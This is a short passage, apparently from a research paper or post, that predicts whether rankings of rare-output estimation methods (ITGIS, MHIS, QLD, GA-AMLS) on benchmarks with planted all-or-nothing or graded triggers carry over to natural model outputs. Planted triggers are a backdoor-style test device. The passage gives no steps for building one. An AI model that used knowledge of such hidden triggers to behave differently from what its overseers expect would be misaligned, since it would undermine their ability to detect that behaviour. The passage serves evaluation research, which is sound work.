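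A mixed result seems most likely. Rankings on all-or-nothing triggers probably won't hold for natural outputs, because importance samplers that work on natural tokens fail on these triggers. Rankings on graded triggers are more likely to hold, at least among the importance samplers. They may still be wrong for QLD and GA-AMLS, whose errors depend on how activations vary together. If so, a planted benchmark could help someone choose between ITGIS and MHIS but not between an importance sampler and QLD.
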